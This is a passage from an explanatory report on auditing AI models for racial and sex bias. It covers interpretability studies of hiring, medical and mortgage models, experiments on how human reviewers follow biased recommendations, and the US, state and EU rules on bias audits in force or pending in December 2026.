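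A further test replaced names with colleges. Applicants affiliated with Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, had an advantage of up to 7.6 points over those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory. The edit reduced this advantage to about 2 points or less. The researchers had derived the edit from scenarios unrelated to colleges, so the reduction is good evidence that the models were responding to race and not merely to the colleges' prestige.

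*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), a follow-up, used a similar technique on dialect. It found that adjusting activations reduced dialect bias more than prompting or light retraining did in all six models tested, though one measure of bias fell by only 7 to 21 percent.

### Sparse autoencoders and a patient's race

Individual activations are hard to interpret because each one contributes to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network meant to separate those concepts. It is trained to reconstruct the activations by combining a few items, called latents, from a large dictionary. To find out what a latent represents, researchers read the passages that activate it most.

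In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) applied autoencoders with about 16,000 latents to two small Gemma models. They ran hospital discharge notes through the models and looked for the latents that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white. Only 4.3 percent of the notes mentioned race. In both models, the most predictive latent responded to phrases such as "African American", but also to mentions of cocaine use, imprisonment and gunshot wounds.

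Auditors also need to check the labels of latents. A public database labeled one latent as referring to vehicle maintenance and repairs because it responded to text about replacing parts, but in hospital notes it responded to heart valve replacements. An auditor who relied on the public label would have misread the model.

To test whether the race latent could affect decisions, Ahsan and Wallace turned it up and asked the models whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Turning up a latent for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. The models named the patient's race when the prompt required it, but their reasoning never cited race as a factor.

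The researchers then tried to reduce bias by switching the latents off, which worked reasonably well when the models invented patients. With no intervention, 88 percent of the smaller model's invented cocaine users were Black. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes lowered the share to 64 percent, and switching off the latent lowered it to 46 percent.

The results were much weaker when the models assessed medical notes or decided whether to give pain relief. Switching off seven to nine race-related latents changed the models' preference for "yes" over "no" by less than 3 percent. It left the racial gap unchanged in three of five tests and reduced it slightly in the other two. A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the tests but overcorrected in the fifth.

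In the hiring study, by contrast, instructions failed and the internal edit worked. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and shifted a whole direction at every layer, while Ahsan and Wallace mainly switched off a few latents at one layer. Medical notes may also be harder to edit, because race can be entangled with conditions more common in one group. Removing all trace of race might then also remove medical information the model needs.

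### Whether an influential representation shows discrimination

Amplifying a representation can change a model's decision even if that representation had no effect on the original decision. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, for example, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was associated with Black or white people. The model approved 27.1 percent of the Black-named applications and 27.3 percent of the white-named ones. The decisions differed within only 22 pairs, with 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black name.

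Inside the model, however, the difference between the two versions grew from layer to layer. Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied that difference by as much as 40 and added it back into the middle layers. In a smaller sample, this turned almost all of the 32 approvals of white-named applications into denials. Making the opposite change to Black-named applications rarely turned denials into approvals. They conclude that testing outputs alone is not enough, because a model can retain a racial signal that later changes could bring out.

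That is a good reason to repeat an audit after every update. It doesn't show that any Black applicant in the original test lost a mortgage because of race, and the nearly equal approval rates suggest that few, if any, did. Some of the push's effect may also have come from its strength rather than from race. As a control, the researchers used differences between names of the same race, which had much less effect, but those differences were also much smaller.

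To connect a representation to one person's outcome, an investigator would have to neutralise it while the model processes that person's file, without amplifying anything, and check over repeated runs whether the decision changes. Neutralising an unrelated representation by a similar amount would show whether any disturbance has the same effect. The investigator would also have to show that the original representation encodes race and not something correlated with it.

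That last step can be difficult even for ordinary job traits. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that the directions for traits such as adaptability and collaboration overlap strongly. Many were related to hiring decisions, but each differed only slightly between acceptances and rejections. An investigator who tested only adaptability could mistakenly name it as the reason for a decision.

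Even a well-supported finding about the model does not show what the employer or hospital did. A recruiter may have ignored the score or rejected the applicant for another reason. A patient's sex can also justify different medical advice, such as a pregnancy test for abdominal pain. The investigator therefore also needs a record of how people used the output and needs to judge whether the difference was justified.

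Finding no influential representation of race or sex would not rule out discrimination either. A model could apply an unjustified requirement, like the trucking company's test, without representing any applicant's sex. Auditors can detect that form of discrimination by examining the outcomes and whether the requirement is relevant to the job.

### Who can use these methods

An outsider can change a file and rerun it without seeing inside the model, but needs access to the product as the employer configured it, including the recruiter's criteria and the cutoff. AIBF needs only two scores per decision, though a language model needs repeated runs. A rejected applicant such as Bhaumik, who never saw her score, can't run this test alone, but an auditor or regulator could with the vendor's cooperation.

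An auditor needs only the text to read a model's explanation, provided that the employer or vendor kept it. Testing whether the explanation is faithful requires rerunning the person's file through the model. With the same kind of access, the auditor can compute attributions using LIME or some versions of SHAP instead of relying on the vendor's figures.

Examining or editing representations requires the weights, so for closed models only the developer, or someone the developer gives access to, can do it. Whether outside auditors should have that access is a policy question. An investigator who wants to know why a particular model rejected someone has to examine that model, because findings from an open model may not carry over. When Tripathy and Buckmann repeated their experiment on Qwen2.5, shifting the internal racial signal had the most effect on decisions about Black-named applicants,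 the opposite of what they had found in Gemma-3.

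## How human reviewers respond to biased recommendations

An audit measures a model's recommendations, but a person usually sees the recommendation and then makes the decision that affects the applicant or defendant. That person may correct a biased recommendation, copy it, or override recommendations more often for one group than for another. Uneven overrides can create a disparity in decisions even when the model's recommendations have none.

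### An even-handed model and uneven overrides

Suppose a model assesses 1,000 equally qualified applicants from each of two groups and recommends half of each group for interview. Recruiters then make the final choice.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model recommends | 500 | 500 |
| Recruiters reject despite a recommendation | 50 of 500 (10%) | 110 of 500 (22%) |
| Recruiters interview without a recommendation | 110 of 500 (22%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
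| Recruiters interview in total | 560 | 440 |

The model's impact ratio is 1.00, but the ratio for interviews is 440 ÷ 560, or 0.79. Recruiters overrode 160 recommendations in each group, so a single override rate would be 16 percent for both and would not show this disparity. An auditor has to count overrides that help applicants separately from those that hurt them.

An audit of the model can also overstate the disparity. If the model had recommended 600 people from group A and 400 from group B, careful recruiters might still have interviewed 500 of each.

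### Copying in a résumé experiment

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how closely people follow biased advice when screening résumés. They recruited 575 people in the United States through an online panel and analysed 1,526 hiring scenarios from the 528 who gave usable data. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates for interview. Four candidates were similarly qualified men, two white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified.

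The AI advice was simulated. In the moderate conditions, it favoured white candidates about as often as three real language models had when ranking résumés, or favoured the other candidates at the same rate. In the severe conditions, it recommended everyone from one group and nobody from the other. The table shows the results for high-paid jobs.

| AI advice | Share of advice favouring white candidates | Shortlists with a white majority | Lower impact ratio |
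|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 0.99 |
| Even-handed | 50% | 49% | 0.98 |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% | 0.71 |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% | 0.58 |
| Moderate bias towards other candidates | 26% | 25% | 0.71 |
| Severe bias towards other candidates | 0% | 9% | 0.57 |

The last column converts the shortlists into selection rates. If 90.4 percent of shortlists contain two white candidates and one other, and the rest contain the reverse, participants select 95.2 percent of the white candidates and 54.8 percent of the others. The ratio between the two rates could not fall below 0.5, because every shortlist in the analysis included at least one candidate from each group.

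Participants showed almost no racial preference when they received no advice or even-handed advice. With moderately biased advice, their choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. They resisted severe bias a little, but it moved their choices the most. The study's headline figure of 90 percent comes from the severe conditions. The moderate conditions are more realistic, and their ratio of 0.71 would still fall below the four-fifths threshold.

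Some participants first took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how readily a person links a racial group with high or low status. Taking the test first made choices against stereotypes about 13 percent more likely, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The effect depended on the status of the job, but not detectably on the AI's advice. The test may therefore have shifted participants' general preferences without making them more independent of the AI.

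Participants who called the AI's advice unimportant were sometimes still swayed by it. Severe bias that matched stereotypes, such as favouring white candidates for high-paid jobs, changed their choices by only 4 percent on average, but severe bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49.3 percent. People may find a familiar bias easier to notice and resist, but this analysis was exploratory.

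The experiment may exaggerate how much recruiters copy AI recommendations. The main candidates were similarly qualified, so participants lost little by following the AI and could reasonably use it to break a tie. The AI also never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment did not test whether participants would have followed plainly bad advice.

### Recruiters who narrowed the gap

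Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, partly corrected a model's recommendations. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs there. Kaya works for Jobindex. For each job, a model recommended 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could review or skip the list before searching the database themselves.

The researchers divided the share of available women who were selected by the share of available men.

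| Candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| Model's top candidates, in jobs where recruiters reviewed the list | 0.710 |
| Candidates recruiters contacted from that list | 0.791 |
| All candidates recruiters contacted in those jobs | 0.854 |
| Candidates recruiters contacted in jobs where they skipped the list | 0.813 |

The rise from 0.710 to 0.791 is the clearest evidence of correction, because both figures come from the same jobs. The difference between 0.813 and 0.854 may reflect the kinds of jobs involved, because recruiters decided when to use the list. The ratios also compare women and men across the whole database, so they would be low in a month with many vacancies in male-dominated trades, even if recruiters treated everyone fairly.

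Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters, who could also look beyond the model's list. Wilson and colleagues' participants saw clues to race and had only five résumés to choose from. Either difference could help explain why the Danish recruiters reduced the disparity while the online participants reproduced it.

Professional experience alone does not prevent reviewers from copying biased recommendations. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants. Some worked alone, while others had advice from a statistical model that used gender and nationality, or from one that ignored both. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, but participants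 followed both kinds equally often.

The professionals favoured women when they worked alone, but favoured men when they used the discriminatory model, which also favoured men. Yet they didn't follow the advice closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. An employer therefore cannot assume that staff who often disagree with a model are immune to its bias.

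### Physicians advised by GPT-4

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model's advice widens disparities in medical decisions. They randomly assigned 50 US physicians to watch a video of either a white man or a Black woman describing the same chest symptoms. The physicians answered four questions about risk and treatment, received advice from GPT-4 on each, and could then change their answers.

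After physicians saw GPT-4's advice, their average accuracy rose from 47 to 65 percent for the man and from 63 to 80 percent for the Black woman. The advice helped both groups of physicians about equally, so the gap between the two patients barely changed, from 16 percentage points to 15. The gap favoured the woman, whereas an earlier study with the same videos had found bias in the other direction.

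The trial doesn't show whether physicians would catch biased advice. For two questions, GPT-4's advice was the same fixed text for both patients, and for the other two, physicians questioned the model freely. The trial also used only one case, with 25 physicians per patient, and changed race and sex together.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment on how often radiologists copy mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions for reading mammograms, supposedly from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

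These errors were unrelated to patients' identity. But suppose a model gives wrong advice to 100 of 1,000 women and 50 of 1,000 men, and clinicians catch half the errors in each group. Fifty women and 25 men would still receive wrong advice, so review would halve the number of people affected, but women would still be affected at twice the rate of men.

### Bail judges and an older risk tool

The evidence on judges comes from older tools, not language models. In Kentucky, a 12-question points system rated defendants' risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial. Judges saw only whether the risk was low, moderate or high (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*). In June 2011, a new state law recommended, but did not require, that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, a payment that a defendant must make to leave jail.

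Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared decisions before and after the change. The recommendation raised the share of white defendants who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points, but raised the share of Black defendants who did so by only 9.4 points. Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the gap would have been 3.3 points, because a larger share of Black defendants had high risk scores.

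Most of the racial difference in the recommendation's effect came from differences between judges. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. When Albright's analysis let the effect vary by judge, the racial difference shrank by 75 percent and was no longer statistically significant. An auditor who examined one judge at a time could therefore find little bias and miss the statewide disparity.

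Reviewers' discretion has had mixed effects elsewhere. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites research on judges in Virginia, who sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score. It also cites a study of child-neglect screening in Pennsylvania, where staff reduced a tool's disparity between Black and white children by adjusting for the tool's limitations.

### "A human makes the final decision"

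Courts have treated human discretion as a safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) describes how the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in sentencing as long as judges decided how much weight to give them.

A good argument for keeping a person involved is that people can use information a model lacks. *Man and machine* (2026) cites research in which some judges outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. Details from case reports helped researchers predict those judges' decisions, which suggests that the judges were using those details. But the weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with out-of-state addresses, even though address was a weak predictor of misconduct.

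Human review also cannot help people whose files never reach a reviewer. If employers read only the highly ranked applications, as the complaint against Eightfold alleges, a recruiter might correct the order of the top 50 candidates but would never see a capable applicant ranked 400th.

A recommendation can also weaken accountability. Albright (2025) estimates that Kentucky's recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases, and suggests that they did so by shielding judges from some of the blame if a released defendant reoffended. A recruiter could similarly blame a recommendation for a rejection. If the vendor then replies that the recruiter made the decision, again nobody has to explain it to the applicant.

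A human decision-maker is therefore weak evidence that a process is fair. Some laws require human review, but a deployer should also have to show what its reviewers change.

### How to tell whether review is meaningful

The first thing to measure is how often reviewers override the model in each direction, separately for each group:

adverse override rate = recommended people whom reviewers reject ÷ all recommended people

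favourable override rate = people not recommended whom reviewers accept ÷ all people not recommended

In the example at the start of this section, the adverse rates were 10 and 22 percent. An auditor would need roughly 140 recommended people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large. Many employers could reach that number sooner than a single recruiter could. The auditor should compare individual reviewers or offices where numbers allow, but also report the combined result, because a disparity may arise mainly from differences between reviewers or offices, as in Kentucky.

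If a model wrongly favours one group, reviewers who correct it will override it at different rates for different groups, so equal override rates are not always desirable. An auditor should have independent experts read a sample of the files, with identity hidden where it is irrelevant, and judge whether each override was justified. The sample should include cases where the reviewer agreed with the model, because a low override rate can mean that the model is accurate or that nobody is checking it.

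A deployer can separate those two explanations by having reviewers record their decisions on a random sample of files before seeing the recommendations, as Goh and colleagues did with physicians. It can also add invented files with deliberately wrong recommendations and count how many errors reviewers catch for each group.

Time records can show when a reviewer decided too quickly to have read the material, such as a recruiter who rejects a two-page résumé after five seconds. But more time does not guarantee independent judgment. Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute for each qualified résumé, and participants still followed the AI's recommendations.

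Reviewers also need real authority to disagree. TechDispatch (2025), a European publication on data protection, lists two common but mistaken assumptions, that human operators have the power to decide and that they have suitable means to override the system. An auditor can check whether disagreeing takes more steps than agreeing, whether it requires a manager's approval, and whether staff who frequently disagree face penalties. Written guidance matters too. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer advice on when to override.

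Finally, reviewers need the evidence behind the recommendation. A recruiter should be able to open the original application and see the criteria and weights that produced its score, even for applicants below the cutoff. The employer should record what the recruiter opened. In Bhaumik's case, such a record could show whether anyone at Microsoft looked at her application before the automated rejection arrived.

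## What laws require an audit to show

From January 2027, an employer that uses scoring software to reject an applicant in Colorado will have to tell her within 30 days what part the software played. The employer will not have to calculate whether the software rejects women more often than men. New York City's audit law does require employers to publish impact ratios, which compare results between groups such as men and women, but it doesn't require them to give a rejected applicant a reason for her result.

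The rules below require up to four kinds of evidence: group statistics, documentation, an explanation to the individual, and human review. Only the EU's AI Act requires some of each, and its main duties do not apply yet.

| Rule | Sector | Evidence required | Enforcer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (US) | Employment | Nothing in advance; in court, proof of adverse impact and of job-relatedness | EEOC, private plaintiffs | In force; federal agencies are retreating from disparate-impact cases |
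| Uniform Guidelines of 1978 (US) | Employment | Selection records by race and sex; a validation study if there is adverse impact | EEOC and other agencies | Withdrawal pending |
| Local Law 144 (New York City) | Hiring, promotion | Yearly independent audit with impact ratios | City worker-protection department | In force |
| Human Rights Act amendment (Illinois) | Employment | Notice of AI use; no discriminatory effect | State human rights department, individuals | In force since January 2026 |
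| Civil rights regulations (California) | Employment | Four years of records; bias testing counts as evidence | State civil rights department, individuals | In force since October 2025 |
| Privacy regulations (California) | Larger businesses, including employers | Risk assessment, notice, explanation on request | State privacy agency, attorney general | Automated-decision duties start January 2027 |
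| SB 26-189 (Colorado) | Employment, healthcare and others | Developer documents, notice, explanation, human review | Attorney general | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Data Privacy Act (Connecticut) | Consumer decisions, such as loans | Reason for an automated decision | Attorney general | Right to a reason since July 2026 |
| AI Act (EU) | Hiring, policing, courts, medical devices and others | Bias checks, technical file, logs, human oversight, explanation | National authorities | Main duties start December 2027 or August 2028 |
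| Section 1557 rule (US) | Federally funded healthcare | Reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination risks in decision tools | Federal health department | Duty took effect May 2025 |
| Health-software certification (US) | Electronic health records | Facts about each predictive tool, including fairness testing | Federal health department | Took effect January 2025; repeal proposed December 2025 |

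### Group statistics and the three-step test

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids job discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It does not require audits, but it determines which statistics matter once an applicant sues. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in 1971, in a case against Duke Power. The company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the job. Congress added the doctrine to the statute in 1991.

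The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) describes the three steps of a claim that reaches trial:

1. The applicant must show that a particular employment practice causes adverse impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less adverse impact.

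Suppose a résumé ranker shortlists 60 percent of white applicants and 42 percent of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.70. A rejected Black applicant would have to show that the ranker caused the gap, rather than recruiters' later choices. The employer could answer that people with higher scores went on to do the job better. The applicant might then show that dropping one criterion, such as an unbroken work history, raises the ratio to 0.85 without making the scores worse at predicting performance. An audit that reports only the 0.70 ratio helps with the applicant's first argument. The employer's answer requires evidence that the scores predict performance, and the applicant's reply requires tests of the ranker with other settings.

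Language models make the first step harder, because the applicant has to name a particular practice and the score may combine many factors. Under an exception in the statute, a court may treat the whole decision process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. An applicant could invoke this exception against a model that turns an entire résumé into one number. It would be harder to use against Gem's product, which scores each of the recruiter's criteria.

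For the second step, employers have relied on the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which also contain the four-fifths rule. The guidelines accept three kinds of validation. An employer can show that test scores correlate with job performance, that the test samples the work itself (such as a typing test for a typist), or that the test measures a trait the job requires.

### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

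On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told the EEOC that the guidelines are unconstitutional. Its main argument is that an employer that fears a lawsuit over unequal results may start making decisions by race to even them out. The office reasoned that because the government may not order private employers to discriminate, it may not pressure them to do so.

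The Office of Legal Counsel's leading example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in 2009. The case shows that the pressure is real, but also that Title VII already forbids an employer to discard a test just because the results are unequal. The office replies that the city felt the pressure even though it was not liable.

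The opinion does not ask for the end of disparate-impact claims. It reads Title VII as a way to detect practices that probably hide intentional discrimination, and it makes each step harder for the applicant:

- **Causation.** The applicant must identify the practice and plausibly allege that it caused the gap at the start of the case, before the employer has handed over its data.
- **Justification.** The employer need only show that the practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores count as job-related unless the applicant shows otherwise.
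- **Alternatives.** The alternative must work equally well at no greater cost or burden. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

In the résumé example, the employer could defend its preference for an unbroken work history by arguing that such a history plausibly signals reliability, without testing whether it does. The applicant's alternative would fail if the employer could reasonably dispute that it predicts performance equally well. An applicant like Bhaumik, who never saw a score, might not get past the first step.

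The opinion also calls validation studies too burdensome. The guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for a study that correlates scores with performance, 19 for one that samples the work and 25 for one that measures a trait. The guidelines require a study only where there is adverse impact, but an employer often can't know whether there is any until it compares results by race.

Statistics would still have a role, because the Office of Legal Counsel accepts them as evidence of intentional discrimination, including in cases about a pattern of conduct. It does not address age discrimination, which comes under a different statute and raises different constitutional questions.

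The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reject the opinion in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that Title VII has never required racial proportionality, that there is no conflict with the Constitution, and that the opinion ignores decades of Supreme Court decisions applying the doctrine. They also object that it offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. That last criticism is fair, because the opinion relies on court cases and legal scholarship and gives no data on how often employers react as New Haven did.

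The presumption of job-relatedness also fits language models poorly. The opinion's examples are requirements that an employer can state in a sentence, and a court can judge whether a diploma plausibly relates to a job. Burrows warns that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. An employer could hardly call such a reason rational without first finding out what it was.

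### What is left of the federal rules

The opinion does not bind courts or private plaintiffs. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that it does not amend Title VII or end claims under state law. It affects federal enforcement, which was already shrinking. An April 2025 executive order had directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). After the opinion, the federal personnel office, OPM, removed references to the guidelines from federal hiring regulations. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also abandoned such cases.

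The guidelines are still in place but may soon be withdrawn. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the EEOC's published agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would withdraw them from January 2027. Law360 reports that the EEOC has sent the withdrawal to the White House for review, but the agency does not appear to have issued the rule as of early December. Other agencies also adopted the guidelines, and the withdrawal would cover only the EEOC's own use of them.

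A separate part of the guidelines requires employers to keep records that allow analysis by race, sex and ethnicity. The employer association DirectEmployers (2026) reports that on 24 June the government extended approval for this record-keeping until June 2029. The EEOC's agenda includes repealing that requirement too, but the agency must first seek public comment on the proposal.

In July, the EEOC also voted 2–1 to propose ending the workforce reports that companies with at least 100 employees have filed every year since 1966, according to *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026). These reports count staff by race, sex and type of job. They don't cover applicants, so they can't replace an audit of a screening tool, but the EEOC has used them to decide what to investigate. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers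 to discriminate in order to diversify.

Withdrawing the guidelines may make life harder for careful employers, who would still have to justify a practice with adverse impact under Title VII but would lose the official method for doing so. Ogletree Deakins thinks courts may keep using the same validation principles. It advises employers to keep their records and to run their statistical analysis through lawyers so that the results stay privileged. Seeking privilege is sensible for a client, but it means a company could know that its ranker disadvantages one group while applicants, researchers and possibly regulators never see the figures.

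SIOP (2025), a professional body for workplace psychologists, argued for keeping the guidelines. It warned that without them "merit" could mean whatever an individual manager thinks it means, and cited research suggesting that well-designed, validated selection can raise productivity by 20 to 50 percent. Its members design and validate such tests, so they have an interest in the outcome. The argument is still relevant because validation checks whether a score predicts good work as well as whether a gap is lawful.

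The retreat extends beyond employment to Title VI of the same act, which forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, including many police forces and hospitals. In December 2025 the Justice Department published a rule removing disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. A police force that the department funds therefore has less reason to measure whether a neutral-looking tool hurts one group.

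### State rules on outcomes

Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to cover AI in employment from January 2026. An employer may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal, and may not use zip codes as a stand-in for such groups. It must also give notice that it uses AI for these purposes. Because the act prohibits discriminatory effects, group statistics are obvious evidence in a dispute, but the act does not require an employer to produce any beforehand.

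An older Illinois law requires figures only from employers that rely solely on AI analysis of video interviews to choose who gets an in-person interview. They must report the race and ethnicity of applicants who advance, of those who don't and of those they hire. The state's commerce department must then report whether the data show racial bias. An employer can avoid the reporting requirement by having a person take part in the choice, even though people often follow a model's recommendations.

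California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems. Employers must keep data from these systems for four years. The regulations don't require testing for bias, but a court can consider whether an employer tested, how good and recent the tests were, and what it did about the results. This is a better incentive than a simple pass mark, because an employer gains little from an old audit of somebody else's data. Under the regulations, a vendor that screens applicants for an employer can also be the employer's agent, which makes it harder for either to disclaim responsibility for the decision.

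### Documentation

Colorado has shifted its AI law from preventing discrimination toward disclosure. Its 2024 act, the first broad US state law on high-risk AI, would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to assess a system's impact every year. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026, then replaced the act before it applied. The governor signed the new act, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. According to Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, it "primarily focuses on notice and disclosure".

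The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires a developer to give deployers a description of the product's intended and harmful uses, the categories of training data, its known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review. Developers and deployers must both keep records for at least three years. These can include version numbers and change logs, which an investigator would need to rerun a decision on the right model. But these documentation duties do not require comparing groups, so a developer that has never tested for bias may have no known limitation to report.

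The act also leaves out much of what language models do. It exempts tools used solely to summarise, translate or draft material for human review of administrative work. It also excludes other summaries for human review unless the system produces a score, ranking, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. A model that summarises a patient's record and omits a symptom could therefore fall outside the act. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the act makes special provision for organisations under the federal health privacy law and for regulated medical devices. The act's list of covered fields includes healthcare and employment, but not policing or criminal courts.

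California's privacy regulations require larger businesses to assess the risks before they use automated technology for significant decisions, including those about hiring and healthcare. Businesses must weigh the benefits against the harm to people's privacy, and discrimination is among the harms to consider. But the underlying statute exempts most medical records covered by health privacy law and does not apply to public bodies such as police forces.

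The EU's AI Act has the most detailed requirements. Its list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications, emergency triage, several kinds of police work and helping judges to apply the law. AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, is also high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training and testing data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to reduce them. Their technical file must describe how they measured potentially discriminatory effects and how accurate the system is for the groups it will be used on. The system must record events automatically, and deployers must keep those logs for at least six months.

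A group comparison under the AI Act usually goes into a file that authorities can inspect, so the public may never see it. The Act also has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule, so an auditor could report a gap in accuracy without knowing how large a gap the authority would accept.

To check for bias by ethnicity, sexuality or health, a developer needs data that European privacy law restricts. The AI Act allows a developer to process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The developer must limit access to the data, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Applicants can still decline to state their ethnicity, so the data will still have the gaps that weakened the pymetrics analysis.

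Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market when the duties start generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities have a separate deadline.

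US health rules are looser. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in federally funded healthcare. Since May 2025, a 2024 rule under that section has required hospitals and other providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the rule concerning gender identity, but the ruling did not address decision tools.

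The rule suits a formula that takes race as an input better than it suits a language model. A hospital that checked only for named variables could miss the risk in a model that infers race from clinical notes. The rule also lets the hospital decide what counts as "reasonable efforts", and requires no particular test or report.

Since January 2025, a second federal rule has required companies that sell certified electronic health records to give users facts about each predictive tool they supply, including how the tool's developer checked its validity and fairness. This helps hospitals, which usually can't inspect a vendor's model. In December 2025, the health department proposed to remove the requirement as part of a wider cut in regulation.

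### An explanation to the individual

In Colorado, a person must be told beforehand that software will influence a decision about them. After an adverse outcome, the deployer has 30 days to give them a plain-language description of the decision and the software's role in it. The person can then ask for the product's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used.

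If the software misreads a rejected applicant's dates of employment and records a three-year gap, she can request her data, correct the dates and ask for a new decision. If the dates are right but the software gives her two points out of five, she has no right to correct the score, because the act excludes opinions, predictions and scores from that right. The deployer may also withhold trade secrets if it tells her it is doing so.

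The earlier act would have required the employer to tell her the principal reasons for the decision. The new one requires only a description of the software's role. An employer might comply by writing that a tool ranked her application and a recruiter considered the ranking. The attorney general must adopt rules on these notices by 1 January 2027 and could require more useful information.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. According to National Law Review, fines can reach $20,000 per violation. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) explains that until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action, if it can be fixed. Applicants can still sue under existing discrimination law, and the act sets out how courts divide fault between developer and deployer. It also voids some contracts in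 which one party agrees to cover the other's liability for discriminatory use of such software. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by Elon Musk's x.AI could delay the act's start.

California's privacy regulations will let people ask how the technology processed their information to produce an output about them and how the business used it. That explanation comes closer to a reason for the decision than Colorado's notice does. But the right covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so an employer whose recruiters properly review each recommendation would not owe the explanation. Colorado's act covers any score or ranking that materially influences the result, even if a person makes the final decision.

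Since July 2026, Connecticut's privacy act has let people question an automated decision with significant effects, learn the reason for it and review the data behind it. Lenders and insurers may have to answer such requests, but employers generally won't, because the act excludes data about job applicants and staff. It also exempts public bodies and most medical records, so it offers little to the applicants, patients and defendants that bias audits most often concern.

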